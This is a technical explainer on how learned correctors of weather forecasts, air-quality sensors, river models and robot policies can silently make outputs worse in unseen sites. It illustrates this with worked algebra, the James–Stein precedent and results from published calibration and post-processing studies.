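# Detecting silent failure of learned correctors in unseen deployment settings

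## What a learned corrector is and when it fails silently

A learned corrector is a trained component that changes the output of an existing model without changing the model itself. Weather services use correctors to remove forecast bias at a particular town, air-quality networks use them to make cheap sensors usable, and robotics researchers attach them to control policies they do not want to retrain. Engineers fit a corrector where they have true values to compare with, but often run it where they have none. There, the corrector can make the output worse, and the data may show no sign of this.

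Denver's Love My Air programme is a typical case. Between January and September 2021 it ran 24 low-cost sensors for fine particulate matter (PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 µm across), mostly outside public schools. Seven stood beside reference monitors, the expensive instruments regulators use, at five locations. In *Calibrating networks of low-cost air quality sensors*, deSouza, Kahn and colleagues (2022) fitted 21 forms of calibration function to data from those locations, from simple linear regressions to random forests, and applied them across the network. A calibration function estimates what a reference monitor would have read from the sensor's raw reading, usually along with the temperature and humidity measured in the same box.

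At the other 17 sensors, that estimate rests on the assumption that the weather and pollution sources resemble those beside the monitors. deSouza and colleagues point out that this is hard to test, because concentrations can vary within a few metres and people often put cheap sensors where little is known about the air quality. The assumption can fail over time as well as over space. One of the more complex regressions, fitted on a few days of early January, had a typical error of 2.8 µg/m³ on those days and 33 µg/m³ over the whole nine months, compared with 6.5 µg/m³ for the uncorrected readings. The researchers could see this because they had monitors at the sites where they evaluated the regression. At a school without a monitor, the regression would still have produced corrected readings, but there would have been no reference measurements to reveal the error.

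### Notation, gain and harm

The base model is the model, simulator, sensor or policy that produces the original output, f. The corrector adds a correction, c, so the corrected output is f + c. If the truth for a given case is y, the correction needed is e = y − f. The error that remains after correction is e − c, which is zero for a perfect corrector.

A label is a ground-truth observation used to score an output, such as an hour of data from a reference monitor. A setting is a unit of deployment with its own relation between inputs and truth, such as a site, hospital, river basin, device or task. An unseen setting is one that supplied no data for training or calibrating the corrector. Settings can be small. In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) paired cheaper sensors with more expensive ones at five places in one university laboratory.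 For carbon monoxide, the cheaper sensor by the window read 1.8 ppm above its partner on average, and the one by the door read 3.7 ppm above, so no single offset would have corrected both. Part of that difference may come from the devices rather than the places, because each place had its own devices.

The gain of a correction on one case is the base model's loss minus the corrected output's loss, where loss is a number that grows with the error, such as squared error. A correction does harm when its gain is negative, meaning the corrected output is worse than the base output it replaced.

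A real equation makes this concrete. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, fitted one formula for PurpleAir sensors, a popular make that costs about $250, at 39 sites in 16 US states:

corrected PM2.5 = 0.52 × raw reading − 0.085 × relative humidity (%) + 5.71

The correction cut the typical error from 8 to 3 µg/m³, and the US Environmental Protection Agency used the formula on its public fire and smoke map before moving to a newer one. Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data*, then compared corrected readings with regulatory monitors in 50 pollution events. The two agreed well in smoke. In dust, the raw readings were much too low because the sensor responds weakly to large particles, and the corrected values were too low by a factor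 of five to six. The table applies the formula at 50% humidity to two invented hours with the same true concentration, chosen to match that pattern. Values are in µg/m³ and rounded.

| | Smoke | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading, f | 103 | 16 |
| Correction, c | −48 | −6 |
| Corrected output, f + c | 55 | 10 |
| Truth, y | 55 | 55 |
| Correction needed, e | −48 | +39 |
| Squared error of the base output | 2,304 | 1,521 |
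| Squared error of the corrected output | 0 | 2,025 |
| Gain | 2,304 | −504 |

In the dust column, the correction has the wrong sign. The result of 10 µg/m³ is close to the average concentration of 9 µg/m³ in the data to which Barkjohn and colleagues fitted the formula, so anyone reading the map would take it for an ordinary day. This is a silent failure, which means that the corrector does harm in a setting without producing an error message, alarm or visible oddity.

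We can learn little about a setting from one hour, so the usual measures are averages. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between output and truth, which is the average of e² for the base model and of (e − c)² for the corrected output. Its square root, the root mean square error (RMSE), is in the units of the measurement; the "typical errors" above are RMSEs. Squaring gives large misses a heavy weight, so one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1. By this measure, a correction harms a setting when the corrected output has a higher MSE there than the base model.

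### Kinds of corrector

Statistical post-processing turns the raw output of a weather model into a better forecast for a given place, usually by regression on past pairs of forecasts and observations. Sensor calibration does the same for instrument readings.

A learned residual on a physical simulator adds a neural network's output to the simulator's output. For example, *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) computes the next state as F₀(x) + G(x), where F₀ is an imperfect physical model and G is a small neural network. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) calls this a "delta" model. Some correctors run inside the simulation, as in *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (2025), which couples neural networks to a climate model. Each correction then changes the state from which the next step starts,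 so an error in the correction can carry forward.

Recalibrating a frozen classifier changes its output probabilities but not its weights. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's scores by one fitted constant to make it more or less confident. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also blends the scaled probabilities with the known labels of similar past cases. Its method is for models that have lost some of their inputs, such as an ECG classifier with only a few leads attached.

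Test-time adaptation adjusts a model or its outputs using the unlabelled data it receives during deployment. A method that changes the model's weights is not strictly a corrector, but an operator who keeps a copy of the unadapted model can treat the difference between the two models' outputs as the correction c.

A takeover module briefly replaces a robot policy's actions. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a monitor watches for stalled motion. When it fires, a small network that reads only the robot's 14 joint angles drives the arm for 40 steps and then returns control to the policy. The loss is 0 for a completed task and 1 for a failed one, and a takeover causes harm when it turns a would-be success into a failure. Because the policy samples its actions at random, two runs of the same scene often end differently even without a takeover,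 so harm has to be measured from rates rather than single episodes.

The stall monitor is a gate, a rule that decides when to apply the correction. When it does not fire, the system keeps the uncorrected base output, called the fallback. Blanket correction has no gate and changes every case. *ARC-STAR* (2026) wraps a correction layer around a frozen neural solver for partial differential equations and gates by location, choosing without labels which blocks of the grid to correct. A label-free signal is any quantity that is meant to indicate error or harm and can be computed without labels.

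### Worse than in training, or worse than the base output

A corrector does harm in a new setting if its corrected output is worse than the base output in that setting. A corrected output that is merely worse than it was in training does not meet this definition.

Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, provides numbers for both. The base model is a 48-hour temperature forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF, an ensemble of 50 runs. Lakatos trained several correctors on 69 German stations and tested them there and on 30 stations that had supplied no observations. The raw forecast had an RMSE of 1.82 °C in both groups. A distributional regression network, a type of neural network, had an RMSE of 1.43 °C at the training stations and 1.62 °C at the unseen ones, where it was clearly less accurate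 but still better than the raw forecast. A regression fitted separately to each station did slightly better than the network at the training stations, with an RMSE of 1.40 °C. Each unseen station had to use the regression from the most similar training station, which gave an RMSE of 1.95 °C, worse than the raw forecast. These are averages over 30 stations, so individual stations may well show the opposite result.

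Base forecasts are not always equally good in both groups. If a foggy valley raises the base model's RMSE from 2 to 5 and the corrected RMSE from 1 to 3.5, the corrected error more than triples, but the correction lowers RMSE by 1.5, compared with 1 in training. In *PeakWeather* (2025), a dataset of Swiss station measurements, even models that had never trained on its stations scored differently on the "seen" and "unseen" groups, because the groups contain different places. The opposite problem is also possible in principle and is easier to miss. At a site where the base model's RMSE is 0.7, a corrector that keeps its training RMSE of 1.0 makes the forecast worse even though its own error has not increased.

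Whether a correction does harm can also depend on the loss, so anyone claiming harm has to state which loss they used. The borrowed regression in Lakatos harms the unseen stations by RMSE, but it still improves on the raw ensemble by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution. That score is 1.07 with the correction and 1.10 without it, where lower is better. The correction therefore hurts a user who needs a single temperature but may help one who needs the odds of frost.

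### Covariate shift and exchangeability

Deployment data can differ from training data through covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the relation between inputs and truth stays the same. For example, a coastal site might have many more humid hours than the calibration sites, but a given reading at a given humidity still implies the same concentration. A corrector will stay accurate at the coastal site if it was accurate at every humidity, but it may not if it was accurate only where training data were plentiful.

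The dust case differs, at least for the national formula. A raw reading of 16 at 50% humidity normally corresponds to about 10 µg/m³, but in dust it corresponds to 55. The inputs look the same even though the true concentration is different. This classification depends on which inputs the corrector uses. Jaffe and colleagues found that the sensor's ratio of small to large particle counts differs between smoke and dust, and they propose a modified formula that uses this ratio and improves the correction for some dust events. If a corrector included that ratio among its inputs, part of the change would be detectable as unfamiliar input.

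Exchangeability is the stronger assumption that one could swap calibration cases and deployment cases without changing their joint distribution. Covariate shift is enough to break it. Statistical guarantees often depend on this assumption. For example, Pham and colleagues bound the probability that their system applies a harmful correction, on condition that calibration and deployment samples are exchangeable. Hourly readings from one monitor may be nearly exchangeable with each other, but they need not be exchangeable with readings from a school across town. If the unit is the site instead, the calibration sites have to resemble a random draw from all the places where the corrector will run. The 39 PurpleAir sites were places where an air agency already kept a regulatory monitor, so they were not a random sample of American backyards.

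### What silent failure is not

Drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and truth. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) starts from a 2006 credit-risk model that, by 2010, badly underestimated defaults among borrowers with low credit scores. After this drift, a correction layer fitted on 2010 data brought the estimates close to the observed rates on held-out 2010 cases. A corrector can also do harm without drift, as early as its first day at a new site. Yun and colleagues test new sites and drift separately in their benchmark, with one test that withholds a location and another that trains on early months and tests on later ones.

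Out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the training data, need not lead to harm either. Jaffe and colleagues found that corrected PurpleAir values were about 20% too low in heavy smoke above 600 µg/m³, which is far outside ordinary conditions. By the correction formula, a true value of 700 µg/m³ would correspond to a raw reading above 1,000, so the correction still removes most of the error. The correction made readings worse during the dust hours, when raw values were modest and familiar-looking.

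Miscalibration means that stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. At the unseen stations in Lakatos, prediction intervals that should have contained the truth 96% of the time did so 61% of the time for the raw ensemble, 93% for the neural network and 92% for the borrowed regression. The two correctors miss the target by almost the same small margin, yet one lowers the RMSE and the other raises it, so calibration is little guide to gain. A pooled calibration figure also may not describe any single setting. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines early predictions of whether an AI agent will complete its task. There, the calibration gap for success was 0.017 over all held-out models and 0.142 for one of them, after adjustment for each model's own success rate.

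Negative transfer occurs when training on additional data from elsewhere makes a model worse at the task in hand. It is a difference between two trained models, whereas harm is a difference between using a corrector and using none. Sheng and colleagues trained one version of their takeover module on rescues from three robot tasks and another on rescues from four. Adding the fourth task's data lowered success on the original three by about three percentage points. On one of those three, hitting a block with a hammer, the four-task version still raised success by 13.5 percentage points over the frozen policy.

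## Why a correction can help on average and harm one setting

Under squared error, the gain on one case is

e² − (e − c)² = 2ce − c²

The term 2ce is positive when the correction has the same sign as the correction needed. The term c² counts against the correction and depends only on its size, so it applies even where the base output was already right. The correction does harm when ce is below c²/2, which happens when the needed correction has the opposite sign to the one applied or is less than half its size. If an output is 3 too low, adding anything between 0 and 6 improves it, while adding 7 or subtracting 1 makes it worse. Absolute error gives the same answer as squared error for any single case, because both increase with the distance between output and truth.

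A correction that is too small loses some of the possible gain but does no harm. *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) compares two kinds of training data for a network that predicts a forecast model's error. When the network was trained on true states, the mean squared error after correction was 33% of the uncorrected error. When it was trained on analyses, which are estimates that combine a forecast with observations, the remaining error was 74% at best. The network trained on analyses generally predicted errors that were too small, but the average gain was still positive.

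Over a whole setting, the average gain is the mean of 2ce − c². If the corrector always adds the same amount c, this becomes 2cē − c², where ē is the average correction the setting needed. Hour-to-hour scatter in e averages out, so only the base model's systematic error at that site matters. Some hours will still get worse at a site that benefits overall. Pham and colleagues improved the average score on every benchmark, yet 17–32% of the corrections their system applied raised the loss by more than their set tolerance. Harm to a setting is more serious than these scattered misses because it persists at the same place.

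### How many sites get worse

Suppose the corrections that different sites need follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the corrector adds 2 everywhere, the constant that minimizes average squared error. This halves the average squared systematic error, from 2² + 2² = 8 to 2² = 4. But adding 2 helps only the sites that need more than 1, and the other 31% or so get worse. A site that needs −3, for example, goes from an error of 3 to one of 5. Squared error falls by an average of 8.1 at the sites that benefit and rises by an average of 5.1 at the harmed sites, which still gives an average reduction of 4 over all sites.

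More generally, let the needed corrections have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the corrector add μ everywhere. For positive μ, the harmed share is

Φ(−μ/2τ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The average gain is μ², whatever the value of τ. A correction of 2 therefore has an average gain of 4 whether it harms 2% of sites (τ = 0.5) or 40% of them (τ = 4), and an operator who knows only the average gain cannot tell these cases apart. The same formula also helps to show how many observations a site needs before its operator can detect harm.

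Site features such as altitude or land cover can reduce the harmed share, because they let the corrector predict a different correction for each site. Only the spread that the features don't explain can then cause harm. If this remaining spread has standard deviation τᵣ, the harmed share among sites with a predicted correction of m is Φ(−|m|/(2τᵣ)). The table applies this formula to the same sites as before.

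| Variance between sites that features explain | Remaining spread, τᵣ | Average squared systematic error after correction | Harmed share where the predicted correction is 2 | Harmed share over all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 24% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6% | 12% |

The last column falls more slowly because a better-informed corrector predicts a correction close to zero at some sites. At those sites it does harm almost half the time, but the harm is small because the corrections are small.

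These figures hold only if the features explain as much at new sites as they did in training. In practice the improvement can be modest. Lakatos blended a neural network's temperature forecasts with those of a station-specific regression. With one blending weight for all stations, the continuous ranked probability score at unseen stations was 0.871, slightly worse than the 0.869 of the network alone. Separate weights for three altitude bands lowered it to 0.861.

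Developers often tune a corrector on its average performance, so they may not notice how much its effect varies by place. The correction in *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) reduced the hourly temperature RMSE by 11% on average, but the benefit varied widely with location. Its developers chose most of its settings by average performance over all the selected sites. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026), which adds a learned correction to the frozen weather model GraphCast, shows one ten-day forecast for Paris and New York. Over the last five days, the correction lowered the error for four of the six combinations of city and variable, but raised it for temperature in Paris and precipitation in New York. A single forecast could easily go wrong by chance, so this example does not show that the correction generally makes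 forecasts worse for either city.

### The James–Stein precedent

Statisticians found a similar trade-off in the 1950s. Suppose we want to estimate several unrelated quantities and have one noisy measurement of each. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that with three or more quantities another estimator always has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula for one. If there are k measurements x₁ to xₖ, each with a noise variance of 1, and S is the sum of their squares, the formula replaces each xᵢ with

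(1 − (k − 2)/S) xᵢ

The James–Stein estimator usually shrinks every measurement towards zero, though other targets, such as the average of the measurements, also work. The expected total squared error is k for the raw measurements. It is always lower for the James–Stein estimates, and falls to 2 if every true value is zero. We can treat the raw measurement as a base output f and the shrinkage as a correction c.

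Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average, the proportion of at-bats that produced a hit, over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, and used it to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinking towards the group's average reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives every player about the same amount of noise. It made the prediction worse for three players:

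| Player | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | Shrunken estimate | Correction needed | Correction applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.346 | 0.290 | −0.054 | −0.110 |
| Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.259 | −0.014 | +0.015 |
| Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.226 | 0.254 | +0.004 | +0.032 |

Swoboda's correction had the wrong sign. Rodriguez needed almost no correction, and Clemente needed slightly less than half of the correction he got. Efron and Morris had deliberately included Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter, so the method was likely to work badly for him.

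When k quantities are estimated together, the expected squared error for one of them can rise to about k/4 times that of its raw measurement. For 18 players the maximum is 4.6 times, although "limited-translation" estimators reduce this by capping how far an estimate can move. The error increases most for quantities far from the rest. According to *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), these outliers also make the method less effective overall.

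Any estimator that lowers the total error must risk raising the error of individual quantities. This is because, as Morris and Lysy (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, no estimator of a single quantity can do at least as well as the raw measurement at every possible true value and better at some. Their example is an index of heart-bypass outcomes at ten New York hospitals. Shrinkage cut the estimated total error from 10 to 4.5 and moved the best hospital's score from 2.05 to 0.64, with no guarantee that this score became more accurate. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would accept a larger error at one hospital in exchange for an equal reduction at another. If some hospitals' errors count for much more than others', even the guarantee of a lower total error can fail.

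Each hospital supplied its own measurement, and the guarantee on the total holds whatever the true values are. A learned corrector has no data from an unseen setting, and nothing guarantees that it will help even on average across settings that differ from those in training.

### Other routes to harm

In the site example, the corrector had the right average, but the sites differed. A corrector can also do harm because it has learned something that does not hold in the new setting.

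Extrapolation is one way a correction can help on average and harm one setting. A flexible corrector can fit its training data closely and still be almost unconstrained outside them. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their corrections continue along a straight line far outside the training data. Suppose the correction needed rises by 0.3 for each unit of some input until it reaches 3 at an input of 10, then stays at 3. If the training data stop at 10, the corrector may continue the slope and add 12 at an input of 40. The squared error there would be 81, compared with 9 without the correction.

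Trotta (2026), in *When Should a Satellite Estimate Be Changed?*, reports a severe case. Neural networks corrected satellite estimates of evapotranspiration, the water that leaves the land through evaporation and plants. At one station that had supplied no training data, 32 records contained physically invalid weather values. The average correction there was 22 mm per day, whereas 95% of corrections in the validation data were below about 1.2 mm. The corrections raised the mean absolute error from 1.1 to 22.7 mm per day. A flexible corrector can therefore add an error many times larger than the one it was meant to remove, although one station with faulty inputs cannot show how often this happens.

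Features can also identify a site. Developers often give correctors the latitude, longitude and altitude of each station. A flexible model can use these values to tell training stations apart and memorise a correction for each, without learning why the station needs it. It then gives a new station the correction for training stations with similar values, even if the new station's errors have a different cause.

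The wind forecasts in Lakatos fit this explanation. The station-specific regressions cut the mean absolute error from 1.23 to 0.88 m/s at the training stations but raised it from 1.18 to 1.43 m/s at the unseen ones. With a longer list of predictors available, the error fell further at the training stations, to 0.83 m/s, but rose to 1.61 m/s at the unseen ones.

A neural network with the longer list of predictors, which includes coordinates and altitude, lowered the error by 0.38 m/s at the training stations but by only 0.05 m/s at the unseen ones. A regression shared by all stations, with predictors chosen from the same list, lowered it by about 0.11 m/s in both groups. The network may have partly memorised the stations, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the other added predictors.

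Distance can also be a poor stand-in for similarity between stations. For temperature, Lakatos also tested a network that shares information between stations within 50 km of each other. It did much worse than the ordinary network at Feldberg, an unseen mountain station at 1,490 m, because it linked stations without accounting for elevation. At Erfurt-Weimar, an unseen station with two training stations nearby, the linked network's mean absolute error was 17% lower than the ordinary network's.

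Training sites as a group may also differ from deployment sites. Suppose that a corrector adds 2 because its training sites needed a correction of 2 on average, but the deployment sites need only 0.5 on average, with the same spread of 2. The average gain is then 2 × 2 × 0.5 − 2² = −2, and the corrector makes 60% of sites worse.

In Trotta's data, a corrector trained on all types of land had a mean absolute error of 0.885 mm per day on cropland, compared with 0.837 for the uncorrected satellite estimate and 0.777 for a corrector trained only on cropland. Many of the same stations appeared in training and testing, so a mismatch in land type may do harm even at familiar sites. The evidence is tentative, though, because Trotta chose this comparison after seeing some of the results, and the gap between the all-land corrector and the uncorrected estimate has no stated uncertainty.

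Pham and colleagues found a clearer failure when they fitted their system to one pattern of missing inputs and reused it on another. The average gain became negative. On a benchmark of muscle signals, the system made harmful corrections in 52% of cases, although it was supposed to keep that rate below 20%.

Sparse local observations do not necessarily make a corrector fail. *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025) describes a corrector that improved forecasts over most of the Atlantic, including low latitudes where observations are sparse. It made forecasts worse only in small areas at high latitudes.

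A base output can also be right because two errors cancel. Suppose a river model calculates runoff as rainfall minus evaporation. In the training basins it overestimates rainfall by 10 mm, so the corrector learns to subtract 10 mm from the runoff. In a new basin the model overestimates both rainfall and evaporation by 10 mm. The base runoff is correct, and the correction makes it 10 mm too low. When e is zero, the gain is −c², so any nonzero correction does harm. Runoff labels from the training basins would not reveal this danger if the evaporation error never occurred there.

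When a correction feeds back into a running simulation, small errors can build up over many steps. If the simulation's current error is d, the model multiplies it by a factor a and adds a new error r at each step, so the next error is ad + r. Suppose that a = 0.9 and r = 0.3 without correction. The error grows at first but levels off near 3 because the model damps old errors. Now suppose the corrector reduces r to 0.1 but also raises a to 1, because the correction depends on the simulation's state. A one-step test shows an error of 0.1 instead of 0.3, but over a long run the corrected error grows by 0.1 at every step and exceeds the uncorrected error from step 29 onwards.

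The correction also changes which states the simulation visits, and it may not suit the new ones. One remedy is to run the corrected model, compare it with observations again and retrain. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) notes that most applications stop after the first round of training, and that nobody appears to have studied whether further rounds converge. Even if they do, some error may remain. For linear dynamics, the process stops when the remaining error has, on average, no effect on the quantities the instruments measure. The simulation could then agree with its observations and still be wrong where there are no instruments.

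### Would training for the worst group solve this?

Average error can be low even if the corrector does badly at one group of sites. One response, often called group distributionally robust optimisation, is to minimise the loss of whichever training group has the highest loss. Suppose nine equally large groups of sites need a correction of +3, a tenth needs −1, and the corrector has no feature that separates them. Minimising the average squared error gives a correction of 2.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.16 in the nine groups and about 13 in the tenth. Minimising the worst group's squared error gives a correction of 1, which leaves a squared error of 4 in all ten.

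The tenth group's squared error is much lower than under the average correction, but still higher than the 1 it would have been without any correction. Worst-group training can therefore harm a training group, because it compares groups with each other and not with the base model. To rule out harm, developers would have to require a gain of at least zero in every group. In this example, the only constant correction that qualifies is zero. A feature that identified the tenth group would allow a useful correction for the other nine, so worst-group training works better when developers know how the groups differ.

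Worst-group training also protects some new settings. If the cases in a new setting are a mixture of cases from the training groups, with the same relations between inputs and truth, the average loss there cannot exceed the loss of the worst training group. The guarantee does not cover a site with a relation that none of those groups had. If such a site needs a correction of −4, the worst-group correction of +1 raises its squared error from 16 to 25. More varied training groups make such a site less likely, but training cannot limit the harm in a group that supplied no data.

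## Measured harm in weather, water and air-quality correction

Researchers measure harm in unseen settings by withholding the labels from some places when they fit the corrector, then using those labels to score both the base output and the corrected output. Few studies do all of this. Some test the corrector only at places that supplied training data. Others don't score the base output, so they can show that the error rose but not that the corrected output was worse than the base output.

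### Weather stations withheld from training

Lakatos withheld stations and scored the raw forecast too. Besides the 30 unseen temperature stations described earlier, the comparison covers wind speed at 182 German stations, 53 of which supplied no training observations. It includes three neural networks, each trained on all the training stations at once, and three regressions. One regression has separate coefficients for each station, one has separate coefficients for each cluster of similar stations, and one uses the same coefficients for the whole country. Lakatos ran every method both with only the mean and spread of the raw forecasts as predictors and with more than 40 predictors.

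The table gives the RMSE for wind speed in m/s, with the long list.

| Method | Training stations | Withheld stations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Transformer (neural network) | 1.13 | 1.61 |
| Regression for each station | 1.16 | 2.58 |
| Distributional regression network | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Graph neural network | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| Regression for each cluster | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Regression shared by all stations | 1.62 | 1.53 |

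The three methods that did best at the training stations did worst at the withheld ones. Someone who chose a method by its accuracy at the training stations would not have chosen either of the two shared or clustered regressions, although both were among the best three at the withheld stations. The regression shared by all stations lowered the RMSE by about 0.2 m/s in both groups.

The station-specific regression more than doubled the mean squared error at the withheld stations. It corrects each withheld station's forecasts using coefficients from the training station with the most similar forecasts. The forecasts come from a grid with half-degree spacing, about 50 km from north to south, so a sheltered valley and an exposed ridge could have nearly the same forecasts but need opposite corrections. This may be why the regression increased the error.

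Six methods, two predictor lists and two variables give 24 comparisons with the raw forecast in each group of stations. At the training stations, the correction had the lower RMSE in all 24. At the withheld stations, the raw forecast had the lower RMSE in nine, four of them by less than 1%. The other five were one temperature run of the graph network and all four runs of the station-specific regression. Seven of the nine used the short predictor list, and the other two were the long-list runs of the station-specific regression. Extra predictors therefore generally helped the methods that pool stations, but not the station-specific regression.

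The raw forecast did much worse by the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole predicted distribution. It beat the corrected forecast in only two of the 24 comparisons at withheld stations, both against the station-specific regression for wind. The raw ensemble is far too narrow almost everywhere, so a corrector that widens it can improve this score even if it shifts the central forecast in the wrong direction. For wind, the borrowed regression's nominal 96% intervals contained 82% of the observations, compared with 59% for the raw ensemble, but the regression's overall score was worse.

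These results are averages over 30 or 53 stations, so they do not give the share of stations that got worse. The significance tests in Lakatos use the distributional regression network as the baseline, not the raw forecast. They also average the scores over all stations in a group before comparing days, so they can show that a difference persists from day to day at these stations, but not that another set of withheld stations would give the same result.

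### Rivers with gauges

Two studies of river flow count the settings that got worse. The first, *Post-Processing the National Water Model with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021), corrects a physical simulator of rivers across the United States. The corrector is an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one day to the next. It takes a year of the simulator's outputs, such as soil moisture and channel flow, together with fixed features of the basin, and estimates daily flow at the gauge. The correction c is the difference between the network's flow estimate and the simulator's.

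The researchers trained the network on 531 basins from 2004 to 2014 and tested it on the same basins from 1994 to 2002. They scored it by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − MSE / variance of the observed flow

A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and a model that predicts the average flow every day has an NSE of 0. At a given gauge, the variance of the observed flow is the same for the corrected and uncorrected outputs, so the NSE falls exactly when the mean squared error rises. A lower NSE after correction is therefore harm in the sense used here.

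The correction raised the median NSE from 0.62 to 0.73. It raised the NSE in 465 basins and lowered it in 66, or 12%. The share depends heavily on what counts as error:

| Measure | Basins that improved |
|---|---|
| NSE | 465 (88%) |
| Timing of peak flows | 488 (92%) |
| Total flow volume | 325 (61%) |

Planning a reservoir's yearly supply depends on total volume, and the correction made estimates of it worse in up to 39% of the basins. The simulator estimated volume better than the corrector in five of 18 regions, including the whole East Coast. The correction also significantly worsened the volume error in the lowest fifth of daily flows, although all the models did badly there.

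Frame and colleagues then tried to predict which basins would benefit, using a regression of the change in performance on basin features, flow statistics and the simulator's own accuracy. On basins left out of the fit, the predicted and actual changes had an r² of 0.89, though a few basins with very large improvements inflated this figure. The improvement depended strongly on how badly the simulator did before correction, which can't be measured without a gauge. They therefore concluded that they could not predict the benefit in ungauged basins, where an operator would need the prediction most.

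In a separate test, the networks were trained on 480 basins and applied to 51 others. An LSTM that used weather and basin features but no simulator outputs did better in the ungauged basins than the correctors did. This shows that access to the simulator's output can make a network less accurate in a new basin, perhaps because the simulator's errors take a different form there from the ones the network learned to interpret. It does not establish that the correctors were worse than the simulator, since the comparison is between neural networks.

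The 12% may also be low for rivers in general, because most of the 531 basins are headwaters without dams or canals, which Frame and colleagues chose to keep the task close to natural runoff. Floods also need a separate score. The corrector raised the median NSE for the highest fifth of daily flows from 0.41 to 0.57, but that fifth includes many days without a flood. *EvoBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same government simulator with several stand-alone neural networks on US rivers. An LSTM had a better average NSE than the simulator, but all the learned models badly underpredicted floods, and the simulator predicted them far better. A corrector built from the same kind of network could also underpredict floods without lowering its average score.

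#### Fine-tuning as a close relative of correction

In the second study, *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) first trained an LSTM to predict river flow from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. In daily use, its input is weather forecasts instead, which have different errors, so they fine-tuned all of its weights on forecasts from 2016 to 2019. Because fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, AIFL is similar to a corrector but not strictly one. The pre-trained copy serves as the base model.

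Taccari and colleagues compared the two copies on the same type of forecasts at 2,003 gauged basins from 2021 to 2024. Their main measure was the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, KGE′, which combines correlation, variability and bias into one score with a maximum of 1. Fine-tuning had these effects:

| Change in KGE′ | Result |
|---|---|
| Basins with any improvement | 44.7% |
| Basins that gained more than 0.1 | 17.7% |
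| Basins that lost more than 0.1 | 22.7% |
| Median change | −0.013 |
| Mean score | from 0.21 to 0.44 |

The mean score doubled even though most basins did not improve. KGE′ has no lower limit, so large gains in a few very poor basins can raise the mean substantially. Basins with marked improvements gained 1.75 on average. If these are the 17.7% that gained more than 0.1, they alone would have raised the overall mean by about 0.31. The mean rose by 0.23, so the other basins would have lost about 0.1 on average.

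The median change in NSE was also negative, at −0.032, so the squared error rose in at least half of the basins. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain most of the larger losses, because when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, the KGE′ of a typical basin varied with a standard deviation of only 0.022.

Taccari and colleagues describe fine-tuning as repairing severe errors in exchange for minor degradation in basins that already did well. In New Zealand's Hokitika River, for example, the pre-trained model persistently overestimated the flow, and fine-tuning largely removed the excess. But roughly 455 basins lost more than 0.1, which is hard to describe as minor. The researchers suggest that future work could fine-tune selectively, and say that the value of the trade depends on which basins matter most.

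All of these losses occurred in basins that were used in training, and only the years were new. AIFL therefore shows that an adjustment can harm many familiar settings while improving the mean, but its percentages do not estimate harm in ungauged basins.

### Air-quality sensors in new places

The relocation problem is that a calibration fitted beside a reference monitor may fail when the sensor moves or when researchers apply the calibration to a sensor elsewhere.

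In Denver, deSouza and colleagues tested calibrations at unseen sites by leaving out each of their five monitored locations in turn. Simple linear calibrations greatly reduced the error at the omitted sites. With nine months of data, more complex methods such as random forests did better on average, but not at every omitted site. Complex regressions fitted to short periods often did worse at the omitted sites than the uncorrected readings.

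The failure described earlier, where a regression fitted in early January had an RMSE of 33 µg/m³ over nine months, would have been hard to foresee from the January data. In those few days, this complex regression had an RMSE of 2.8, compared with 3.1 for a simpler one, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the harmful version. Adding two weeks of May data lowered the nine-month RMSE to 6.7, still slightly worse than the 6.5 for the raw readings.

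The choice of calibration also affects decisions at schools without reference monitors. deSouza and colleagues applied 89 versions of the calibration across the network and, for each version, found the sensor that showed the most pollution in each hour. On average, 4.4 different sensors ranked worst in a given hour, depending on the version. Without reference monitors at those sensors, nobody can tell which version is right.

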